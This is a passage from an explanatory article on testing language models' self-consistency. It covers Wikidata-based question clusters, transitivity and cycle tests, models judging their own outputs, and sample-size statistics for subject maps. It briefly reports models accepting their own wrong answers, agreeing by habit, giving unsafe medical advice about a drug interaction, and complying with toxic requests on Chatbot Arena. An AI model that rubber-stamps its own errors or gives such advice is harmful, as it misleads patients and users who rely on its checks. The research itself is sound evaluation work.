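Most clusters contain four questions about one link. For the link between cardiac surgeon and surgeon, they are:

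- Is cardiac surgeon a subconcept of surgeon?
- Is cardiac surgeon a type of surgeon?
- Is every kind of cardiac surgeon also a surgeon?
- Is cardiac surgeon a subcategory of surgeon?

There are three possible outcomes.

| Answers | Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Consistent agreement | The answers match each other and Wikidata |
| No, no, no, no | Consistent disagreement | The answers match each other but contradict Wikidata |
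| Yes, yes, no, yes | Inconsistency | The answers contradict each other |

For a false link, such as one between cardiac surgeon and dermatologist, four noes count as consistent agreement and four yeses as consistent disagreement.

The models gave inconsistent answers to about 10% of clusters and consistently disagreed with Wikidata on about 2%. Consistent disagreement stayed below 6% for every model in every subject. In about 85% of these cases, the model denied a link that Wikidata contains, and in the rest it affirmed one that Wikidata lacks. Rosariou's documentation for the dataset, *Using KGs to test knowledge consistency in LLMs*, gives a range of 6% to 20% for inconsistent clusters.

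The study's main chart, a consistency map, gives percentages of inconsistent clusters. Software was among the most reliable subjects. Music genres did worst and stood out in every model. Neither larger nor newer models did noticeably better overall.

Some of the gap between subjects may come from the design of the test, because the mix of clusters varied between subjects. The last column of the table gives the share of clusters about unrelated concepts, where the right answer is no.

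| Subject | Clusters | Questions per cluster | Clusters about unrelated concepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Academic disciplines | 443 | 4.20 | 70% |
| Software | 849 | 4.49 | 67% |
| Natural disasters | 357 | 4.52 | 63% |
| Home appliances | 421 | 5.67 | 62% |
| Financial products | 725 | 4.57 | 60% |
| Medical occupations | 740 | 4.94 | 52% |
| Dishes | 1,220 | 5.15 | 43% |
| Music genres | 2,136 | 6.09 | 38% |

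The cluster counts are sums of the figures in the documentation. Uceda-Sosa and colleagues report the same totals for six subjects but different ones for music genres (1,990) and software (249). The 249 may be a misprint for 849.

Music genres had the longest clusters on average, and a longer cluster gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each answer has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. A cluster of four questions would then be inconsistent 8% of the time and a cluster of twelve 22% of the time. At the average cluster lengths for software and for music genres, the rates would be roughly 9% and 12%.

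Music genres also had the smallest share of clusters about unrelated concepts, which are probably the easiest type. For an earlier version of the test, described in *Reasoning about concepts with LLMs*, Uceda-Sosa, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) chose pairs of concepts that were far apart in the hierarchy, such as surgeon and hypnotherapist. A fairer comparison between subjects would use only one type of cluster, such as the four-question clusters about links that Wikidata contains.

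Some of the answers that count as inconsistent don't contradict each other. One cluster of twelve questions in the documentation covers whether an orthopedic surgeon is a surgeon, a medical specialist and a medical occupation. If a model answers yes to "surgeon" and no to "medical specialist", it has made a mistake. But those answers are contradictory only if the model would also answer that surgeons are medical specialists, and the cluster contains no question about that.

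Other answers marked inconsistent are defensible. In the 2024 study, Mixtral 8x7B replied that an orthopedic pediatric surgeon might work in infection control, although this wasn't the surgeon's main field. The researchers accepted that this was technically correct but marked it inconsistent because the model had answered a plain no to dozens of similar questions.

### Why music genres did worst

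Uceda-Sosa and colleagues suspected that Wikidata caused some of the trouble with music genres, so they counted how often the models' individual answers contradicted each of its links. The 100 links with the most disagreement accounted for 48.8% of all disagreements about music genres. Most of these links were in three areas: English folk and country music, jamgrass (a mix of bluegrass and jam-band rock), and Christmas genres such as carols and hymns.

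People also disagree about categories in these areas. Some treat country music as another name for folk music, while some Wikidata contributors define it as a more specific North American genre. Wikidata's music hierarchy is also deep, with many fine distinctions that other databases may not make. If a category has no settled meaning, a model can reasonably accept that one genre is "a type of" another but deny that every example of the first belongs to the second.

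This is good evidence that Wikidata's categories explain part of the music result, but it doesn't show how large a part. The count measures disagreement with Wikidata, while the map measures disagreement between a model's own answers. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. Music specialists could review the 100 links, and the researchers could then recalculate the scores without the doubtful ones.

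### KonTest: places and music

A similar test gave different results for music. *Knowledge-based Consistency Testing of Large Language Models* (Rajan, Soremekun and Chattopadhyay, 2024) introduced KonTest, which also generates yes-or-no questions from Wikidata. It covered places and music, but its music questions were about which songs belong to which albums and artists, which is far more clear-cut than genre. The models tested, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B, are now well out of date.

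In one example, GPT-3.5's answers placed Kinawley in Ulster and Ulster in Ireland, but placed Kinawley outside Ireland. This breaks transitivity if "Ireland" means the same thing in both answers that mention it. The word can mean either the island or the state, and the border between the state and Northern Ireland runs through Ulster.

Of 9,979 valid tests, 1,917 (19.2%) revealed an inconsistency. The two subjects changed places depending on the kind of test.

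| Test | Places | Music |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same question in different wordings or conversations | 20.4% inconsistent | 22.4% inconsistent |
| Transitivity | 9.7% inconsistent | 6.3% inconsistent |

Both gaps between the subjects are small, and each subject had only 50 chains of facts, so either could be due to chance.

The models break transitivity much less often than they give conflicting answers to reworded questions, largely because transitivity is harder to break by chance. A song, its album and its artist form a chain with three links, so random answers would break the rule 12.5% of the time. The models broke it 6.3% of the time for music, about half the random rate. When they answered two wordings of a music question in separate conversations, their answers conflicted 26.1% of the time, which is also about half the rate for random answers.

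KonTest also gives better scores to models that tend to say yes, because every question is about a link that exists. Falcon often answered yes regardless of the question. It denied only 3.1% of the links between places under both wordings, compared with 29.6% for GPT-3.5, and so appeared to know the most geography. The IBM benchmark includes false links to guard against this.

The four models rarely all failed on the same facts. Of 1,330 distinct errors, 874 occurred in only one model and 15 occurred in all four. If Wikidata had been the main source of the errors, they should have overlapped much more, so the inconsistencies in KonTest are more likely to come from the models themselves.

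### Counting cycles

The tests above check a few answers at a time. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, combined hundreds of answers into one score. They asked a model which item came first in every pair from a set, then drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be lined up with every arrow pointing forward. This is impossible if the model puts A before B, B before C and C before A, because the arrows form a cycle.

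The inconsistency score reflects the smallest number of arrows that would have to change to remove every cycle. Finding that number is very slow for large sets, so Lin and colleagues estimate it. They sort the items by how many arrows point at each one and count the arrows that point backward in that order. This estimate can overstate the inconsistency but never understate it.

A set of 20 items has 190 pairs, and each pair appears in both orders, which gives 380 answers. At most 190 arrows would need to change, so the score is the number of backward arrows divided by 190. DeepSeek-R1's score of 1.05% on recent dates means two arrows were backward.

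The table gives scores for five of the 12 models on three sets of dates and on the positions of 20 US cities. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | Cities, east–west | Cities, north–south |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% | 25.5% |
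| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 74.8% | 75.1% |

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were less consistent on ancient dates than on recent ones, but Qwen3-235B was more consistent on ancient dates. Llama-3-8B did far worse on east–west positions than on north–south ones. Lin and colleagues explain that many models make mistakes with negative longitudes, such as when comparing −82° with −91°. A poor geography score may therefore be due to arithmetic. Ancient dates could pose a similar problem, since years BC count backward.

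Even a perfect score doesn't mean that the order is correct, since a model that reversed every date would produce no cycles at all.

### Bird families and genera

Numerical estimates can also be checked this way when one group is nested inside another. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small test based on the classification of birds. An order contains families and a family contains genera, so a genus can't have more species than its family, and a family can't have more than its order. Taxonomists regularly split and merge bird species, so a model has good reason to be uncertain about the exact numbers.

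The author had six models from Anthropic and OpenAI estimate the size of various groups, with a separate session for each group. Each estimate included a middle value, a low value that the true number should fall below only 10% of the time, and a high value that it should exceed only 10% of the time. Violations of the nesting rule were rare, with only two clear cases, both from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the weaker models.

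The test had only 54 items per model, which the author acknowledges is too few to rank the best models. By the author's rough estimates, separating Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.8 would take about 1,000 items, and separating Sonnet 5 from Opus 4.8 would take more than 3,000. The author also wasn't sure that the models understood the low and high values, although none of them gave the three numbers in the wrong order.

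Finding only two violations is also weak evidence that the models know bird taxonomy well, because the nesting rule catches only large errors. If a family has 250 species and one of its genera has 10, a model that gets the family's count right could overestimate the genus's count twentyfold without breaking the rule.

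## Checking whether a model accepts its own answers

Tests based on logical rules or knowledge graphs depend on relations that researchers supply, but a model can also be tested on material it writes itself. Researchers first ask the model to produce something with a stated property, such as a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). They then show the same model what it wrote, in a new prompt that includes nothing else from the first exchange, and ask whether the text has that property. Generator–evaluator agreement is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the original instruction.

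*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) gives a well-known example of a model rejecting its own answer. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. The mistake here was in the verdict, but when a model rejects a rhyme it wrote, the mistake could as easily be in the rhyme. A model that misunderstands slant rhyme can also write a bad example and then approve it.

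As in KonTest, a habit of saying yes can inflate the score. To avoid this in arithmetic, Li and colleagues had the model write a correct answer and an incorrect one, so that always approving would be consistent only half the time. With trivia questions, the model had to pick out its own correct answer from a pair labeled A and B in random order. Guessing would give 50% on either kind of test. GPT-4 agreed with itself on 95.3% of the trivia questions, but on only 62.0% of arithmetic puzzles that required changing one number in an equation to reach a new total.

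### Correcting for guessing

Two-step tests call for the same correction that Richardson and colleagues apply to logical rules:

corrected score = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a new fifth option, "None of the above", becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. If the model picks the correct option 77% of the time, its score is (0.77 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.71. On a yes-or-no test, where guessing is right 50% of the time, the same 77% gives a score of (0.77 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.54. A negative score means that the model did worse than guessing.

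The formula adjusts for the number of options but not for a habit of choosing one of them.

### Incoherence in three fields

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, used the two-step test to check whether models that misapply a concept do so consistently. The test covered 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as the haiku, 9 ideas from game theory such as the zero-sum game, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept, for a total of 2,880 texts. In a separate query, each model then judged whether its own text was an example. Since half the texts were non-examples, a model that always answered yes would do no better than chance.

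The incoherence score is twice the share of mismatches, or 1 minus the chance-corrected score. A score of 0 means that every verdict matched the model's earlier work, and 1 means that the model did no better than a coin toss. All the models tested are now old. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on literary techniques, so 35% of its verdicts contradicted its own earlier work.

| Model | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
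|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.44 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| o3-mini | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Average of all nine models | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.04 on game theory corresponds to about 47 mismatches in 90 texts, which is statistically indistinguishable from tossing a coin. In the same field, o3-mini had one mismatch.

Game theory appears to be the least coherent field on average only because of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without them, literary techniques are less coherent, with an average of 0.16 against 0.12 for game theory. The result for psychological biases is more stable, as they have the lowest or joint lowest score in eight of the nine models.

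Recognizing their own answers doesn't mean that the models knew psychology best. DeepSeek-R1 correctly classified all 110 of the examples and non-examples of biases it had written. When it had to spot the same biases in Reddit posts, it agreed with a panel of psychologists only about 59% of the time. Models may write textbook cases of a bias, which are easier to recognize than ambiguous real posts.

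A model's consistency also depends on the kind of output it is judging. In another procedure, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model write new questions about a concept, answer them, and grade both its answer and a version to which it had deliberately added an error. On a scale where 1 is again chance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score of the nine models, 0.36, while o3-mini, which had been nearly perfect at recognizing its own examples, scored 0.66.

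### Twelve tests and 491 concepts

The largest study of this kind is by Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. It covers ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, DeepSeek Chat, and Mistral Large. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a question from one of five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work.
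2. Ask the model whether the question relies on a concept and, if so, to name it in no more than three words.
3. Have the model produce something that depends on the concept.
4. In a new prompt, have the same model judge or solve what it produced.
5. Record 1 if the result matches the original instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

A concept here is a reusable rule or category, such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack. Single facts don't count, so the second step removes a question about which tribe Crazy Horse led. The scores therefore measure how consistently a model applies concepts and are poor evidence of how well it recalls names and dates.

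The models named 491 concepts, and the study collected 3,951 results from 12 tests in three families. Two tests use altered multiple-choice questions. One is the "None of the above" test. In the other, the model rewrites the question so that the option just before the original answer becomes correct. Four tests concern rationales, the explanations a model gives for an answer. The other six, which Mancoridis and Hitzig call ontological, concern examples and properties of a concept.

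The table gives averages over the ten models for the rationale and ontological tests. All ten end in a yes-or-no verdict.

| What the model has to produce | Verdict matches | Corrected score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | 83% | 0.66 |
| Right answer, wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, wrong reasoning | 90% | 0.79 |
| Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |
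| An example of the concept | 94% | 0.89 |
| A non-example | 83% | 0.67 |
| An example and attributes it has | 89% | 0.78 |
| An example and a list with at least one attribute it lacks | 96% | 0.91 |
| A list of examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A list of properties the concept reliably has | 89% | 0.77 |

Scores range from −0.08 to 0.91, so an average over the suite depends heavily on which tests it includes. The worst result came from the test of incomplete reasoning. In one case, GPT-5 had to explain a diagnosis of a girl's knee pain while leaving out something essential. It cited her age, injury and symptoms but not the scan described in the question, and then denied that the explanation was incomplete. Whether an explanation is complete is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these mismatches may reflect a vague standard rather than a contradiction.

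A model can also score lower because it judges its own answers strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example of a concept and described it as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important. It later judged that the example did not have all these attributes. A reader could reasonably question at least one of them.

The results are fairly repeatable. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the cases five times each, an average of 92% of the runs agreed with the most common result for that case. They also used an automatic checker to test whether models had followed the formatting instructions. It flagged 37 of 200 outputs, but they found nothing wrong with the ten flagged outputs they reviewed by hand. The formatting check didn't cover content, so it doesn't show whether, for example, an explanation meant to be incomplete really was.

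### A habit of answering yes

In all ten tests in the table, "yes" is the consistent verdict, even for the non-examples, because the model is asked whether its text is an *invalid* example. A model that always answered yes would score a perfect 1.00 on all of them. A model that answered yes 90% of the time, regardless of the input, would score 0.80, which is above the ten-model average on eight of the ten tests. The same model would score 0 on the balanced tests that Li and colleagues designed for arithmetic.

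Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their suite doesn't fully separate consistency from a tendency to agree. The low score for incomplete reasoning shows that the models don't accept everything, but a milder tendency to agree could still raise some models' scores more than others'.

Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because some models lean toward "no" instead. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. One form offered two named options, such as "valid" and "void", and another asked "Is this clause valid?" In English, switching to yes-or-no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option (here, "void" or "no") by 31% to 203%. When the question became "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so that "no" meant the clause was valid, four of the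 five models still leaned toward "no". Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. A safer design would ask half the questions in reverse, so that neither answer is favored.

### What the scores leave out

Several kinds of items never reach the final scores. The percentages below apply to the cases that reached each check.

| Reason for exclusion | Share excluded |
|---|---:|
| The model named no usable concept | 15.3% |
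| The model got the original multiple-choice question wrong | 13.0% |
| "None of the above" made no sense as an option | 25.2% |
| The model refused to write the rationale | 7.6% |

Each exclusion has good reasons behind it. For instance, testing a model with a "None of the above" option would be odd when the existing options already cover every possibility. But the second exclusion creates a problem for mapping. If a model got 40% of the multiple-choice questions in a subject wrong, its consistency score would come only from the other 60%, and the subject would look better than it should.

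Exclusions also differ between models. GPT-5.2 refused to give a deliberately false explanation in answer to a 56-year-old's question about exercise. The refusal was sensible, but it removed the item from the model's score. Mancoridis and Hitzig therefore describe their results as consistency among eligible items, which don't represent the full range of questions in the benchmarks.

A further difficulty is that the model under test supplies the concept labels. Two models may give different names to the idea behind the same question, or a question may involve several ideas when the model can name only one. Scores for what looks like the same concept may then be based on different questions.

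There are also too few results to map concepts. The 3,951 results cover 491 concepts, or about eight per concept, divided among ten models and 12 tests. Each combination of model and test has about 33 results, which is enough to compare models roughly but not to compare concepts within a model.

### Making the same mistake twice

A model may accept its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when checking as it did when answering. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh prompt. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from the other five without being told which model had written them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting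 for how lenient each judge was and how plausible each model's errors were.

Hiding the answer didn't help much. When the models solved the problems again without seeing their first attempts, 79% of the new answers matched the original error or were compatible with it. These rates may not carry over to larger models or to questions without images, but they show that a model can often agree with its own answers and still make many mistakes.

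Developers can also raise agreement directly. Li and colleagues trained a model only on cases in which its answer and verdict agreed, without using an answer key. For Alpaca-30B, an early open model, agreement rose from 60% to 93%, but the accuracy of its verdicts improved by only about 6%. More recently, *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) introduced a training method that raised the correlation between the two roles by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making the verdicts worse. A higher score in a newer model could therefore reflect better knowledge, training for agreement, or both.

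### The clinical study

Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested whether models that agree with themselves make fewer mistakes in practice. They used a collection of medical errors from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), in which language models played doctor and patient, and other models looked for the doctor's mistakes. In one conversation, the "doctor" suggested an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination can cause bleeding in the stomach or gut.

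Another model turned each mistake into a short case that could be answered in one reply. Proniakin and colleagues kept the cases that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, and medical experts confirmed 215 of those they reviewed (211 without duplicates). A language model then graded the answers of 12 models. GPT-5.2 got the most cases right (53%), and Mistral Large got the fewest (13%).

Mancoridis and Hitzig selected 49 medical concepts from the labels attached to these mistakes, such as epilepsy and triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). For each model and concept, they calculated three numbers:

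- Mistake vulnerability, the share of the confirmed mistakes on that concept that the model repeated.
- Accuracy on related questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. This averaged 90%.
- Self-consistency, the average corrected score over the 12 tests.

Many mistakes involve more than one concept, so each mistake's weight is divided equally among its concepts. Suppose three mistakes involve low blood pressure, one alone, one with a second concept and one with two others. Their weights for low blood pressure are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If the model repeats the first and third mistakes, its vulnerability for that concept is (1 + 1/3)/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 0.73.

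Gemini 3 Pro dropped out because its interface closed during the project. The remaining nine models gave 440 model–concept pairs. Mancoridis and Hitzig fitted the relationship

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency

and gave more weight to pairs that rested on more mistakes. If consistent models were safer, β₂ would be negative. It came out at +1.116, so the more consistent models repeated *more* of the mistakes at a given level of exam accuracy. An increase of 0.1 in self-consistency goes with odds about 12% higher. For a model that repeats 70% of the mistakes, that would mean about 72%.

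Results from the same model tend to resemble each other, as do results on the same concept, so the 440 pairs provide less evidence than 440 independent observations would. Allowing for both kinds of resemblance (two-way clustering) gives p = 0.036, which means that an association at least this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time if there were no real association. The evidence may be weaker than this p-value suggests, because there are only nine models and four of them come from one company.

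When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and the association was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). Knowing that a model was more consistent on epilepsy than on asthma didn't help predict which of the two it would make more mistakes on.

The result also depends on the incomplete-reasoning test. Without it, the coefficient for the comparison between models falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.236). Mancoridis and Hitzig see a parallel with triage, where models often give broadly correct advice but leave out urgent safety instructions. But a model does well on this test by recognizing that its own reasoning is incomplete, so one would expect it to leave out less. Another possible explanation is that compliant models write flawed explanations when told to and also accept a patient's own account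 too readily, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

Mancoridis and Hitzig stress that the study is observational, so it can't show that consistency causes mistakes. It also measures how often models repeat errors chosen because GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had made them, not how often models make mistakes in medical use generally.

### What this means for a consistency map

A person reading down a model's column in a consistency map is comparing concepts within that model. The clinical study doesn't support using this comparison as a guide to safety. It doesn't show that a model is either safer or more dangerous on the concepts where it scores high. The positive association applies only to comparisons between whole models.

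It also doesn't prove that differences between concepts are meaningless, because there is little data for each pair. The spread of the published scores implies that each of the 12 tests ran only once per pair, so changing one yes-or-no verdict moves a pair's score by 0.17. If the tests had nothing in common, chance alone would give the pairs' scores a standard deviation of about 0.19. The actual standard deviation was 0.21, so most of the variation looks like noise. On the other side of the comparison, the results for 63% of the pairs were based on the equivalent of two mistakes or fewer.

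Measurements this rough could easily miss a real relationship within models. The 95% confidence interval for the within-model coefficient runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, which is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. To settle this, researchers would need fewer concepts, many more trials and confirmed mistakes per concept, and questions on which "no" is the consistent answer as often as "yes".

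## Turning test results into a map of subjects

The tests described so far score single items or small groups of related items. To turn these scores into a map, researchers sort the items into subjects, check that items in different subjects are comparable, and average the scores. A mistake at any of these steps can make two subjects look different when the model is equally consistent in both.

### Dividing knowledge into subjects

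The most familiar division is by school and professional subject. The benchmark MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), covers 57 subjects. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. Its categories are easy to understand, but some combine a field with a level, such as high school mathematics or college physics, and one is called "miscellaneous". Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, dropped the miscellaneous category because its questions had too little in common. The other 56 subjects had between 91 questions (college physics) and 1,534 (professional law), with a median of 173.

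The IBM map used branches of Wikidata's hierarchy instead. This gives each subject an explicit boundary, but any confusion in the hierarchy carries over into the map, as it probably did for music genres. A third approach is to divide by economic sector. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) covers 42 topics in six fields chosen partly for their economic importance, so it suits readers who want to know where a model could be useful at work.

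Researchers can also let the questions determine the subjects. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, sort the questions in a benchmark into a tree of skills in four steps:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires.
2. Another model converts each description into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the questions into groups with similar skills, then splits each group again, until every branch ends in a single question.
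4. A language model labels each group by summarizing the labels below it.

A researcher can then score every group at every level. Zeng and colleagues used accuracy and win rates, but consistency scores would work the same way.

Such a tree can show differences that an average hides. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the problems about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that use trigonometry to analyze geometric figures. Consistency can vary in the same way. Suppose an algebra test has 50 questions on basic arithmetic, where a model's consistency is 0.98, and 50 on abstract algebra, where it is 0.70. The average of 0.84 describes neither group. Zeng and colleagues therefore report a group as weak only if its score is significantly below a chosen threshold and the same is true of each of its larger subgroups. Under this rule, the weakness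 would be reported for abstract algebra rather than for algebra as a whole.

Dividing a test into more subjects leaves fewer questions in each. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the example of FrontierMath, which has about 300 advanced mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

A low score in one group may also come from a fault in the test. Zeng and colleagues applied their method to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. In a group of prompts about sensitive communication, two much weaker models outranked GPT-4. Many of the prompts were toxic requests, and voters had preferred models that complied over models that refused. Reading the questions in a low-scoring group is an easy way to catch problems like this.

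### Making the questions comparable

If a model is more consistent on geography than on law, the difference may come from the questions, which can vary in difficulty, answer format, the number of plausible answers and how settled the field is.

**Difficulty.** Models tend to answer easy questions consistently and to vary more when they have to guess. Suppose a model's consistency is 0.95 on easy questions and 0.75 on hard ones, in both geography and law. If 80% of the geography questions are easy but only 40% of the law questions are, geography will score 0.91 and law 0.83. Giving easy and hard questions equal weight in each subject brings both scores to 0.85.

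Question difficulty varies widely between MMLU subjects. Xie and colleagues analyzed answers from 4,272 open models and found that more than half of the models answered any given marketing question correctly, but fewer than half did so for most abstract algebra questions.

To adjust for difficulty, researchers first have to measure it, and many use item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses a common version in which the probability of a correct answer is

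P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher and a is 1, the chance is 73%. Researchers estimate all these values together from a table of many models' right and wrong answers. They can then compare the consistency of questions with similar difficulty, or include difficulty as a variable in a regression.

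These estimates need many different models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) points out that asking one model repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add another test taker. Even the 4,272 models in the MMLU data provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would, because about 98% are community-made variants, mostly of a few original models.

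Difficulty estimated from models' answers can't distinguish hard questions from questions in a subject that models know poorly. Takayama and Shimizu estimated difficulty separately for each MMLU subject, so a value of 1 in law doesn't mean the same as a value of 1 in marketing. Putting every subject on one scale wouldn't fully solve the problem. If most models are weak on case law, its questions will look difficult, and adjusting for difficulty will hide part of the weakness that the map is supposed to show.

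*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) gives an example from programming. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects. For a typical AI system, differences between projects accounted for 3.4% of the variation in results, but only 1.2% after adjusting for how often other systems solved each task. The drop of 2.2 percentage points could be due to harder tasks in some projects or to a weakness that the systems share.

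An outside measure of difficulty, such as students' exam results, would help separate the two. Models' own ratings are a poor substitute. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) compared such ratings with the actual difficulty of questions from ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. On language-heavy questions, Claude Sonnet 4's ratings had the smallest average error, but their rank correlation with actual difficulty was only 0.30. The quality of the ratings also varied between subjects, so using them could create new differences on a map.

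Matching avoids the need to measure difficulty at all. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions in different languages, on the assumption that translation doesn't change how hard a question is. In the simplest form of item response theory, the log-odds of a correct answer are ability minus difficulty. The difference between two languages is therefore

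(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

and difficulty cancels out. A law question has no exact counterpart in music, so researchers can't match questions across subjects in this way. They can, however, compare changes within each question. For example, they could measure how much consistency falls when they reword the law questions, and whether it falls by the same amount in music.

The type of question affects consistency even when the subject stays the same. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), DeepSeek answered 44 questions about one research paper eight times. Using a single paper held the topic constant, but the paper was in the prompt, so the test didn't measure trained knowledge. Similarity between runs averaged 0.664 overall and 0.750 on descriptive questions, such as which data the researchers had used. It was lower on questions with more open-ended answers.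 A subject with many descriptive questions would therefore look more consistent than one with few.

Multiple choice removes some of this variation, but the results may not carry over to free text. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) cites earlier evidence of low agreement between the two formats. Consistency also varies between multiple-choice benchmarks. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models on average gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70% to 85% of questions, but were less consistent on the benchmarks OpenBookQA and especially RACE. A fair map would use the same format, and preferably the same kind of source, for every subject.

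Guesses match more often when there are fewer plausible answers to choose from. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the distinct answers in Wikidata for various relations. There are 88 for the constellation an object belongs to, 96 for a singer's voice type, and about 1.7 million for what something follows in a series.

Suppose a model always gives the same correct answer to 70% of the questions in each of three subjects. It picks at random among the plausible answers to the rest, with each equally likely.

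| Plausible answers | Average agreement between two answers | After chance correction |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The correction is the formula used earlier for logical rules and two-step tests, and it gives the right figure in every row. It fails if the model favors one option when it guesses. With two options and an 80–20 preference, guesses match 68% of the time instead of 50%. Agreement rises to 0.90 and the corrected score to 0.81, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

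**How settled the field is.** Some questions, including some about music genres, have no agreed answer. No formula can correct for this, so specialists have to remove those questions. In fields where the facts change, adding a date to the question ("as of January 2026") helps.

### Error bars and sample size

The usual way to score a subject is to average within each item first and then across items. Faghih and colleagues, for example, average accuracy over the wordings of each question before averaging over questions. If they had pooled all the answers, a question with ten wordings would have counted five times as much as a question with two. Pooling also makes error bars too narrow because several answers to one question aren't independent observations, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains.

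The items in a test are a sample of all the questions researchers could have asked about the subject. The standard error estimates how much the average score would vary between such samples. It equals the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items.

Suppose two subjects have 50 items each and mean consistency scores of 0.90 and 0.84, and the standard deviation is 0.20 in both. The standard error of each mean is 0.20/√50, or 0.028. The standard error of the difference is

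√(0.028² + 0.028²) = 0.04

The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.04, or about −0.02 to 0.14. The data are consistent with no difference, but also with a difference more than twice as large as the one observed.

Miller gives a formula for planning a test that is large enough. Applied to two separate sets of items, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20² + 0.20²) / 0.06² ≈ 175

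where n is the number of items needed in each subject. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 if it exists. With only 50 items per subject, the chance is about one in three. Because the difference is squared, detecting a gap of 0.03 would take four times as many items, or about 700 per subject. The median MMLU subject, with 173 questions, is therefore about large enough to detect a gap of 0.06 but far too small for a gap of 0.03.

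### Why more repeats can't replace more items

Asking each question more often makes each item's score more precise, but it doesn't make the sample of items more representative. The variance of a subject's average is approximately

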